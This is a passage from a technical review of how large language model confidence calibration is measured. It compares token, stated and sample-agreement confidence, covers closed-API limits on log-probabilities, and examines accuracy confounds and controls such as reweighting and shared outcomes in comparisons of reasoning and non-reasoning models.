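Tao and colleagues did compare the two, and conclude that post-training lowers ECE under all three of their methods. Their full results for six sizes of Qwen3 don't support this for token confidence:

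| ECE, base → post-trained | Token | Stated | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.711 → 0.663 | 0.321 → 0.356 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.539 → 0.499 | 0.334 → 0.337 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.403 → 0.370 | 0.329 → 0.328 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.359 → 0.320 | 0.307 → 0.299 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.335 → 0.266 | 0.284 → 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.324 → 0.264 | 0.269 → 0.243 |

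In all six pairs, the base model is better calibrated when measured by token confidence, and the post-trained model is better calibrated when measured by stated confidence. This is the most consistent reversal in any of these studies. Qwen3-4B is the cleanest comparison because post-training left its accuracy almost unchanged (52.6% before and 52.9% after). In the two largest models, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points, which probably explains much of the improvement in the calibration of stated confidence. It can't explain why the calibration of token confidence got worse, since higher accuracy would normally reduce the ECE of an overconfident model.

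The GPT-4 report and Tao and colleagues' findings on stated confidence can therefore both be right. Post-training may make token probabilities a worse measure of correctness while teaching the model to write more sensible percentages. However, post-training doesn't always improve stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, a study of 30 models, found that instruction-tuned models had a higher ECE than base models when confidence was measured this way. That study used different models, easier classification tasks and a scale from 0 to 10, and any of these could explain the difference.

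Post-training improved the discrimination of token confidence, measured by AUROC, in five of the six Qwen3 pairs, even as its calibration got worse. In Cacioli's four-model study, token confidence was more informative in the base version of Llama 3 8B than in the instruction-tuned version on TriviaQA (0.300 against 0.263), but slightly less informative on the second question set (0.145 against 0.157). The effect of post-training on calibration differs between methods, and for stated confidence and discrimination it may also vary within a single method.

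### Rankings that survive a change of method

Some rankings barely depend on the method. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-235B had the lowest ECE in Tao and colleagues' study by stated confidence (0.025) and by hedging (0.015), and the second lowest by token confidence (0.048). Its accuracy in the full results was 88.0%, one of the highest in the study, which could explain much of its low ECE. Tao and colleagues instead describe its accuracy as only moderate, at 67%, and take this as a sign that good calibration is a separate skill. Its AUROC by hedging was 0.762, slightly below Qwen3-0.6B's, so its lead in ECE doesn't extend to AUROC.

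Tao and colleagues also tested seven Qwen3 models for sample agreement. Token confidence, stated confidence, hedging and two versions of sample agreement all ranked these models in the same order on ECE. This was also their order by accuracy, which ranged from 24.8% to 69.7%. Switching on reasoning in eight sizes of Qwen3 similarly lowered ECE in 23 of 24 comparisons across three methods, and it raised accuracy in all eight models, for instance from 52.9% to 76.6% in Qwen3-4B.

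When one model is far more accurate than another, changing the method is unlikely to change which has the lower ECE. The ranking is therefore robust to the method, but it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang and colleagues found that many such rankings change once accuracy is controlled for. The method matters most when models have similar accuracy, as the models a buyer or researcher is choosing between often do.

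Models may also differ less in self-knowledge than these tables suggest. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For each pair of models, they measured the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance on the same questions. If models know their own abilities, a model that says yes should be right more often than one that says no. The average correlation was 0.037 on factual questions from SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

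These small correlations disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, except on the MATH benchmark, where the average correlation was 0.072. That correlation came from pairs with one reasoning model and one ordinary model, because reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers also asked the model the confidence question 20 times. In six of them, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's correctness better than its own repeated judgments did.

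This evidence concerns discrimination and comes from yes-or-no answers, which are cruder than percentages. It doesn't imply that models have similar ECEs. Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree about which factual questions are hard and differ mainly in how readily they say yes. So two models could rank every question identically and still have very different ECEs because one is bolder. Boldness was fairly stable across benchmarks, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Hsiao's one-line warning about overconfidence changed how boldly models answered, and it affected some much more than others. If an ECE ranking by stated confidence mostly reflects boldness, it makes sense that the warning could reorder the models.

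## What closed APIs allow an evaluator to measure

An evaluator can check whether a ranking depends on the method by measuring every model in several ways. Anyone with the hardware can calculate all four kinds of score for a model with public weights, but the provider of a closed model decides what its API returns. Providers don't share activations, which rules out probes, and over the past two years OpenAI and Google have also reduced access to log-probabilities.

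### Access by provider

Hsiao listed log-probability access for closed models up to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The table combines that list with the providers' documentation up to November 2026 and with settings researchers and developers have used. "Top tokens" is the most alternative tokens per position for which the API returns log-probabilities.

| Model | Released | Log-probabilities | Top tokens | Temperature |
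|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 | Adjustable |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 | Adjustable |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 | Adjustable with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Only with reasoning off | Not stated | Adjustable with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | No | – | Fixed |
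| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 | Adjustable |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | No | – | Adjustable |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | – | Adjustable |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | No | – | Fixed |

GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperatures, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). In the rest of the GPT-6 family, support for them depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove both options unless the effort is "none". That level is available on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

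Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities for any Claude model, according to Hsiao. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the temperature setting. For an earlier version on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says developers must either set the temperature to 1.0 or omit it. The table covers models only up to GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.1, so it doesn't show what GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 allows.

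Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them from newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a tool for building more reliable applications. Hsiao dates their removal to Gemini 3 Pro, but developers in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been getting them from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the requests suddenly began to fail. A sound study of token confidence in those previews could therefore be impossible to repeat now.

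The companies' documents give no reason for these limits. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked whether the change was a bug or a decision. Someone who was apparently on Google's staff replied that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Anthropic lists "reasoning extraction" among its grounds for declining a request, so it seems to hide reasoning text on purpose, but that doesn't explain why it withholds log-probabilities.

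### Access that depends on the request

A small change in the request can decide whether an API returns token log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of each token they wrote. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but asking the other three for two or more caused a server error. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, more than the maximum in Hsiao's list, but got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a third user reports that the log-probabilities came back empty whenever the request required the reply to fit a fixed data format. Many evaluators use such formats so that a program can grade the answers.

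An evaluator can't calculate P(True) exactly without the probabilities of the alternative tokens. In the earlier example, the model gave "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" a probability of 0.2, so P(True) was 0.75. If the API shows only the 0.6, "False" could have any probability from 0 to 0.4, so P(True) could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00.

Closed APIs also restrict particular protocols. Ma and colleagues improved token calibration by averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning. That requires probabilities for the reasoning tokens, but OpenAI encrypts the reasoning it returns for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic doesn't always return the text of a model's thinking. Kim and Kang put a chosen answer into a model's reply and had the model write only the probability. This can't be done with Claude Fable 5.2, because its API rejects any request that supplies the start of the reply.

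### A planned comparison that shrank

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They planned to compare stated and token confidence but could do so for only three models: GPT-4o and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. OpenAI's o3 returned no log-probabilities and ran only at a temperature of 1, while the other models ran at 0. DeepSeek's API returned no log-probabilities they could use, although the weights of both DeepSeek models are public. The comparison also leaves out the three Claude models and the two Gemini 2.5 models.

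For the three remaining models, the two methods had similar ECEs, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. Token confidence tended to be higher. Michael and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the models reasoned before answering and had often named the answer before writing the scored token.

The three models were also unrepresentative, since all were ordinary chat models and none of the study's five reasoning models was included. The two kinds of model differ on LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues designed. Each prompt gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability, so researchers can compare the two instead of waiting for the outcome.

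| | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 0.142 |

Some reasoning models probably drew on memorised life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in about half of o3's responses and over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost none in the responses of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were lower than any chat model's. So the study compared stated with token confidence only in models whose stated confidence was less well calibrated, at least on this test. Stated confidence might have had a clearer advantage if the comparison had included o3 and the Claude models.

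For GPT-4o, Michael and colleagues received only the five most probable tokens at each position, although Hsiao gives the limit as 20. They set the probability of any answer option missing from those five to zero. This can only raise the confidence in the chosen option, because the evaluator divides its probability by a smaller total.

The size of the error has a limit. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen letter, $S$ the total for all the letters that appear, and $u$ the most that the missing letters could have between them, then

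$$\frac{p}{S + u} \le c \le \frac{p}{S}$$

Suppose the top five tokens are A at 0.60, "The" at 0.15, B at 0.10, "Answer" at 0.05 and "I" at 0.04. These add up to 0.94, so the missing options, C and D, can have at most 0.06 between them. The true confidence in A, as a share of the probability on all four options, is therefore between 0.60 / 0.76 = 0.79 and 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. Setting the missing options to zero gives 0.86. Michael and colleagues expected this to have little effect on their results, which is reasonable when a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. The error matters more for models that spread their probability or often start with a word instead of a letter, so it could distort a comparison between two models even when the API returns the same number of top tokens for both.

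### Log-probabilities that arrive but say little

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked nine models yes-or-no questions from three datasets and got log-probabilities from only two, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. The seven that returned none include Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, whose full-size version Hsiao lists as returning the top 20 tokens. Some log-probabilities may therefore be missing because of the services the researchers used to access the models, not because of the models themselves.

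In the two models with log-probabilities, 65% to 94% of the token scores were above 0.99. This was a problem for a user who wants to accept confident answers and send the rest to a person. Sun and colleagues tried 200 evenly spaced cut-offs between 0 and 1 and looked for the one that accepted the most answers while keeping the error rate at or below 5%. With GPT-4o mini's raw token scores, the best cut-off accepted only 0% to 5% of the answers, because most of the scores were above the highest usable cut-off. After temperature scaling, the best cut-off accepted 63% to 75%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a user who could set a cut-off such as 0.99973 would have done equally well without it.

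Stated confidence was coarse in a different way. Sun and colleagues converted each answer and its confidence into a probability of "yes", and these scores ranked cases well for the stronger models. But each model used only 1 to 13 distinct confidence levels on each dataset, with a median of 6, and typically 58% of the answers shared the most common level. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations of model and dataset they tried. An evaluator without access to log-probabilities can't recover the fine scale of log-probabilities by asking the model for more digits.

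### Gaps that follow the provider

Whether a closed model can be scored on token confidence depends on which company made it and when, so the missing scores aren't random. A token-confidence ranking of closed models can't include Claude, and its newest entries from Google are Gemini 2.5 models. Averaging the available scores therefore doesn't estimate how well calibrated closed models are in general, and testing the included models on more questions doesn't fix this.

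*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tests a confidence measure that combines token probabilities with a check on whether a model's explanations contradict one another. The measure had a lower ECE than stated confidence on three fact-checking datasets. On one of them, ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.129 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four closed models tested were versions of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5. Because the measure needs token probabilities, nobody outside the companies can run the same test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Among closed models, the advantage over stated confidence is therefore established only for ones that the providers have since replaced.

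An evaluator can get token scores from GPT-6 Sol by turning reasoning off, but many customers don't use that configuration. In the Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested, switching reasoning on raised accuracy and nearly always lowered ECE, so a result from one mode is a poor guide to the other. If a table compares GPT-6 Sol's token confidence without reasoning to its stated confidence with reasoning, any difference could come from the confidence measure, the reasoning mode, or both.

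Researchers can avoid mixing methods by omitting any that a closed API doesn't support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of models that look at a screenshot and choose where to click. It tested 27 methods on four open models. On GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it tested only the eight that work without internal signals and did not substitute similar methods for the rest.

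Their results also give evaluators no reason to fill the gaps by assuming that the best method on open models will be best on a closed one. For each combination of model and dataset, they ranked the methods by how well the scores separated right clicks from wrong ones. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.705 between pairs of combinations with open models, but only 0.08 between open and closed models, which were compared on the eight methods available for both. Clicking on a screen is an unusual task for a calibration study, though, and small differences can easily change a ranking of eight methods.

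### Using stated confidence for every model

Hsiao addresses these problems by relying on stated confidence, which works on every API and will keep working if providers withdraw more features. On this view, users lose little when log-probabilities disappear, because they see only the model's text.

Hsiao also argues that stated confidence has become the better signal in recent GPT models, based on how well each score matched human ratings of summaries. The evidence comes from the four GPT models that returned log-probabilities. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for up to 20 top tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for only up to 5. The token method averages over the possible ratings from 1 to 5, so the lower limit may have had little effect. Still, it could have made the newer models' token scores slightly worse, regardless of how well those models judge summaries.

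The argument against comparing models by stated confidence alone is that a method available for every model can still suit some of them better. In Tao and colleagues' study, a table of only stated scores would have left out GPT-4.1's low token ECE. Hsiao's own results also show that changing the prompt can change the models' ranking, even when stated confidence is the only measure used.

Sending every model the same prompt does not test them under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra always reason before they answer, while GPT-6 Luna can answer directly. The default reasoning effort is high on Claude Fable 5.2 and medium on GPT-6.1 Sol, so an evaluator who keeps the defaults compares them at different settings. Even when the settings have the same label, models from different companies may do different amounts of reasoning.

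To make any claim about calibration beyond the percentages users read, an evaluator needs a second method alongside stated confidence, and on most closed APIs that has to be sample agreement. Some models have a fixed temperature of 1.0, but the evaluator can set the adjustable models to 1.0 as well. Cost is a larger obstacle. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 answers to each of 1,000 questions from Claude Fable 5.2, and each answer takes 2,000 tokens including the thinking. At $40 per million output tokens, that costs $4,000, while one answer per question with a stated confidence costs $80. By comparison, Michael and colleagues' entire study of 11 models cost about $1,500.

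### What the companies could publish

These limits don't apply to the providers. They have the weights, so they can calculate token confidence after any prompt, sample as often as they like and train probes. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found nine reports that include no calibration results, although each covers dozens of other benchmarks. They present their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

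Six of the nine reports describe models with public weights: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Outsiders can measure these models' confidence by any method. The omission matters more for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because their developers may be the only ones able to produce some of the results.

A company can publish such results without opening its API. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included token calibration before and after post-training, although customers couldn't get GPT-4's token probabilities at the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the extra work would be small, because most benchmarks already grade each answer as right or wrong and the evaluator only needs to add a confidence score.

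Companies' published results would be comparable only if they used the same method and protocol. If OpenAI reported token confidence and Anthropic reported stated confidence, a table of their results would again mix two methods. A company that can measure every signal could also choose the one on which its model looks best, so evaluators should at least name the signal they tested, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense request. Outsiders could repeat a stated-confidence test of Claude Fable 5.2 if Anthropic published the prompt and settings, but they could not check a token-confidence result.

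## Accuracy as a second confound, and study designs that control for both

Even if every company published calibration results using the same method and protocol, the most accurate models would probably still look best calibrated. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang and colleagues argue that a model that is right more often gets a better ECE and Brier score even if it expresses confidence in the same way as a less accurate model. Differences in accuracy, rather than in method, could therefore explain many published rankings.

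### How accuracy improves the score

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and a share $a$ of its answers are right. All the answers fall in one bin, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q|$$

Each right answer adds $(1-q)^2$ to the Brier score and each wrong one adds $q^2$, which gives an average of

$$\mathrm{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

If a model always states the same confidence $q$, and $q$ is above 0.5, its Brier score falls as its accuracy rises. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33 when it is right 60% of the time. At 80% accuracy, its ECE is 0.10 and its Brier score is 0.17, although its confidence hasn't changed.

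The same thing happens when confidence varies. Let $\mu_1$ be a model's average confidence in its right answers and $\mu_0$ its average confidence in its wrong ones. If the model is overconfident in every bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ECE} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1)$$

If a model's confidence averages 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, its ECE is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.13 at 80%. AUROC compares the confidence of a random right answer with that of a random wrong one, so it stays the same if only the proportion of right answers changes.

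Raw ECE measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy on the test questions, so it is the relevant figure for someone who will use the model on similar questions. Accuracy becomes a confound when an evaluator uses raw ECE to claim that one model is better than another at judging its own answers.

### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three controls. The simplest keeps only questions with shared outcomes (both models right or both wrong), so the two models have the same accuracy on those questions. In their experiments, this kept a median of 78.0% of the questions and never less than 55.2%.

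Another control keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. If the two accuracies are $a_A$ and $a_B$, the weights are

$$w = \frac{a_B}{a_A} \text{ for right answers,} \qquad w = \frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A} \text{ for wrong ones.}$$

Reweighting a model's answers to lower its accuracy from 90% to 60% means counting each right answer as 0.67 of an answer and each wrong one as 4. A few wrong answers can then dominate the result. GPT-OSS-120B got 93% of 200 LiveBench reasoning questions right at high reasoning effort and 69% at low effort. Reweighting the high-effort answers to 69% accuracy gives the 14 wrong ones 31% of the total weight.

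The remaining control has both models rate the same candidate answers, drawn from both models. This removes the difference in accuracy, but it measures how well each model judges the other's answers as well as its own.

The researchers applied the controls to eight pairs of open models. Three pairs were models of different sizes, and the other five were the same model with more and less reasoning. They used five question sets and measured confidence in three ways: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. This gave 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence measure.

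Without any controls, the accuracy gap between two models correlated at −0.670 with their ECE gap, so a larger lead in accuracy usually came with a larger advantage in ECE. The model with the better raw ECE stayed ahead under all three controls in only 28.3% of the 120 combinations. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other.

The effect of a control also depended on the elicitation method. For stated confidence, the most common result was that reweighting and shared outcomes both changed the winner but shared candidates did not (35.0% of cases). For sample agreement, the most common result was that only shared candidates changed the winner (also 35.0%). P(True) had no dominant pattern. Reweighting alone changed the winner in 22.5% of cases, and shared candidates alone did in 20.0%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a correction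 for accuracy works the same way for every method.

Many of the reversals are uncertain. At least one control changed the ECE winner in 86 of the 120 cases, but each case had three chances to show a change. When Yang and colleagues required the 95% confidence intervals to support opposite winners before and after the control, the number fell to 31 (25.8%). For the Brier score, the same requirement reduced the number from 84 to 45.

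### The controls applied to two calibrated models

A fair control should not make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. The following test applies the paper's formulas to an invented case that is not in the paper. One model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time, so both have an ECE of zero.

| Comparison | 90% model | 60% model |
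|---|---|---|
| Raw ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, 90% model reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |
| ECE, 60% model reweighted to 90% accuracy | 0 | 0.30 |
| ECE, shared outcomes | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Reweighting gives the more accurate model an ECE of 0.30, because its stated confidence is still 90% while its weighted accuracy is 60%. Reweighting the less accurate model to a higher accuracy instead would reverse the result, so the choice of target accuracy determines which model looks better calibrated.

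The shared-outcome row assumes that the two models make their errors independently, so both are right on 54% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. Accuracy on the questions where their outcomes match is therefore 54/58, or 93%. This is close to one model's stated confidence and far from the other's, so two controls meant to correct the same problem favour opposite models.

The same flaw can create a false ranking reversal. If the 60% model's stated confidence were 62% instead, its raw ECE would be 0.02, and the perfectly calibrated 90% model would correctly rank first. After reweighting, the 90% model would rank second, with an ECE of 0.30 compared with 0.02 for the 60% model.

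The reason is that calibration depends on how often a model is right. Among answers with a given confidence $c$, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid c)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid c)} = \frac{a}{1-a} \cdot \frac{\Pr(c \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(c \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Reweighting changes $a$ but not the last fraction, so it changes the correct confidence for every answer while the model's actual confidence stays the same. As Yang and colleagues state, this assumes that a model's confidence in its right answers, and in its wrong ones, should be comparable after the shift in accuracy. A well-calibrated model would violate this assumption because it would be less confident on questions that were harder for it.

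Reweighting is still useful for checking whether a raw advantage depends on accuracy, but it can't show which model is better calibrated when the models' accuracies differ widely.

### Whether reasoning improves calibration

Reasoning usually raises accuracy, so the dispute over whether it also improves calibration is a good test of these controls. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Across six question sets, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

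That count may be unreliable because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical scores in every column, which could be a copying error. The full results also contain a fourth exception, where R1-Distill had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on one set of maths questions (0.105 against 0.094).

Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement. On the two factual question sets, the reasoning model was less accurate than its counterpart in five of twelve comparisons but had the lower ECE in all five. For overconfident models, lower accuracy would normally raise ECE.

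The prompt matters here too. One of the five is the comparison between GLM-4 and its reasoning version, GLM-Z1, on a set called NonambigQA. Yoon and colleagues repeated it with a prompt that let the models state any probability:

| | Accuracy | ECE, ten ranges | ECE, any number | AUROC, ten ranges | AUROC, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| GLM-Z1 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.721 | 0.784 |

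Accuracy was within about a point of these figures under the second prompt. When the models could state any number, the reasoning model had the higher (worse) ECE in three of the eight comparisons across the four families and two factual sets, but it had the higher AUROC in all eight. Its advantage in discrimination therefore depended less on the prompt than its advantage in calibration did.

The best evidence that reasoning itself helps comes from an experiment that barely changed accuracy. GPT-4.1 edited R1-Distill's reasoning to remove alternatives and backtracking, and R1-Distill then gave an answer and a confidence based on the edited text. On TriviaQA, accuracy went from 72.7% to 73.1%, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734.

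Removing only hedges such as "maybe" also raised ECE, to 0.109, but it increased AUROC to 0.837. The hedges seem to have lowered the model's confidence without making it a better predictor of which answers were right. Similarly, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models, found that training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgments often didn't predict whether the answer was right.

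All of Yoon and colleagues' results use stated confidence. The full results of Yang and colleagues make it possible to check other methods, because they include raw scores for four models with more and less reasoning. These are counts, from the published scores, of how often more reasoning came with a lower raw ECE:

| | Stated confidence | P(True) | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factual question sets | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
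| Three reasoning question sets | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

On reasoning questions, calibration always looks better with more reasoning when measured by stated confidence, and usually looks worse when measured by sample agreement. On MMLU-Pro, for example, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.251 to 0.126 but raised that of sample agreement from 0.048 to 0.069. The accuracy gain was the same for both methods, from 70.9% to 85.6%, so accuracy alone can't explain why they disagree. One of the nine P(True) cases is doubtful because its scores are identical to those for stated confidence.

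The result also depends on the metric. In the same comparison, the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's sample agreement improved from 0.115 to 0.092, even though its ECE got worse.

Reasoning's advantage in stated confidence mostly disappears after controlling for accuracy. On the reasoning questions, more reasoning had the lower ECE in only 2 of 12 cases after reweighting and 3 of 12 on shared outcomes. But this doesn't show that reasoning harms calibration. Reasoning doubled Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveBench, from 38.5% to 77.0%, and reweighting that far would penalize even a perfectly calibrated model. Comparing models on shared outcomes can also favor the less accurate one. When two overconfident models have the same accuracy on the questions compared, the one with lower average confidence gets the lower ECE, and a model that is right less often on the whole test ought to be less confident.

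*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) offers a possible reason why sample agreement behaves differently. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3 and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. With reasoning on, this probability rose in all ten combinations of model size and question set. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

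The difference in accuracy could have caused this, because the reasoning mode gets fewer problems wrong, and those are probably harder. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. The probability still rose in all nine combinations that had enough problems. When wrong answers agree more often, sample agreement is more overconfident on those questions, which could contribute to the higher ECEs. At the 8-billion-parameter size, a higher log-probability of the answer predicted correctness with reasoning off but errors with reasoning on.

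Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, seem to directly contradict Yoon and colleagues. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked it to guess whether the experts had rated their confidence as low, medium, high or very high. As the thinking budget increased from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

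Lacombe and colleagues use the word calibration differently from Yoon and colleagues. They compare the model's guesses with the experts' confidence in a statement, whereas Yoon and colleagues compare a model's confidence in its own answer with whether that answer is right. A model could guess the experts' labels badly and still report low confidence in those guesses. Lacombe and colleagues also change the length of reasoning within a model, while Yoon and colleagues mainly compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning after the models had finished, calibration didn't necessarily improve further.

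### Other ways to design the comparison

An evaluator can measure every model with every method on the same answers, which keeps each model's accuracy fixed. The size of the interaction between model and method is

$$(\mathrm{ECE}_{A,1} - \mathrm{ECE}_{B,1}) - (\mathrm{ECE}_{A,2} - \mathrm{ECE}_{B,2})$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the models and 1 and 2 are the methods. For Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on MMLU-Pro, the difference is −0.125 by stated confidence and +0.021 by sample agreement, so the interaction is −0.146. A value near zero would mean that the choice of method hardly affects the comparison.

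A full table shows which rankings survive a change of method, but it takes more work to produce, and closed APIs leave gaps in it. It also may not show a single best method, since Xia and colleagues found that none of their ten methods was best on every metric. Nor does a full table remove the effect of accuracy from the comparisons within each method.

Recalibration tests whether models differ in the information in their scores or only in how they use the scale. The evaluator has each model answer the same graded questions, fits a separate map from confidence to accuracy for each, and compares the models on new questions. Platt scaling, for example, uses

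$$g(c) = \sigma(\alpha c + \beta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns the sum in a logistic regression into a probability. If $\alpha$ is positive, the map is strictly increasing, so $g(c^+) > g(c^-)$ exactly when $c^+ > c^-$. AUROC therefore can't change. In Xia and colleagues' results, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of sequence likelihood from 0.39 to 0.28 on PopQA and raised it from 0.08 to 0.10 on SciQ, while AUROC stayed at 0.84 and 0.68. Isotonic regression can turn different scores into ties, so it can change AUROC slightly.

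Recalibration removes the overconfidence that users would actually see, and it leaves accuracy in the Brier score. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The evaluator can correct for this by comparing each model with its own constant forecast:

$$\mathrm{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{a(1-a)}$$

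A skill of 0 means the model's confidence is no more useful than that constant. The two perfectly calibrated models in the earlier test both score 0, so this measure doesn't penalize either for its accuracy. But skill doesn't measure calibration alone, because better discrimination also raises it, and the same calibration error lowers it more at high accuracy, where the denominator is small.

Applying the formula to published scores gives mixed results for reasoning. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, skill on TriviaQA rises from 0.10 for GLM-4 to 0.17 for the reasoning model GLM-Z1. In Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, reasoning lowers the Brier score of stated confidence from 0.187 to 0.112 because accuracy rises, but skill falls from −0.04 to −0.11.

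Some measures from psychology are also designed to separate confidence from performance. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the meta-d′ framework, which includes the M-ratio, whenever the task allows it, but notes that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is independent of performance. Grading errors can also create a false link between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence appears. In Cacioli's four-model study, less accurate models at first seemed to have more informative token confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. After Cacioli corrected the grader, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on the other question set.

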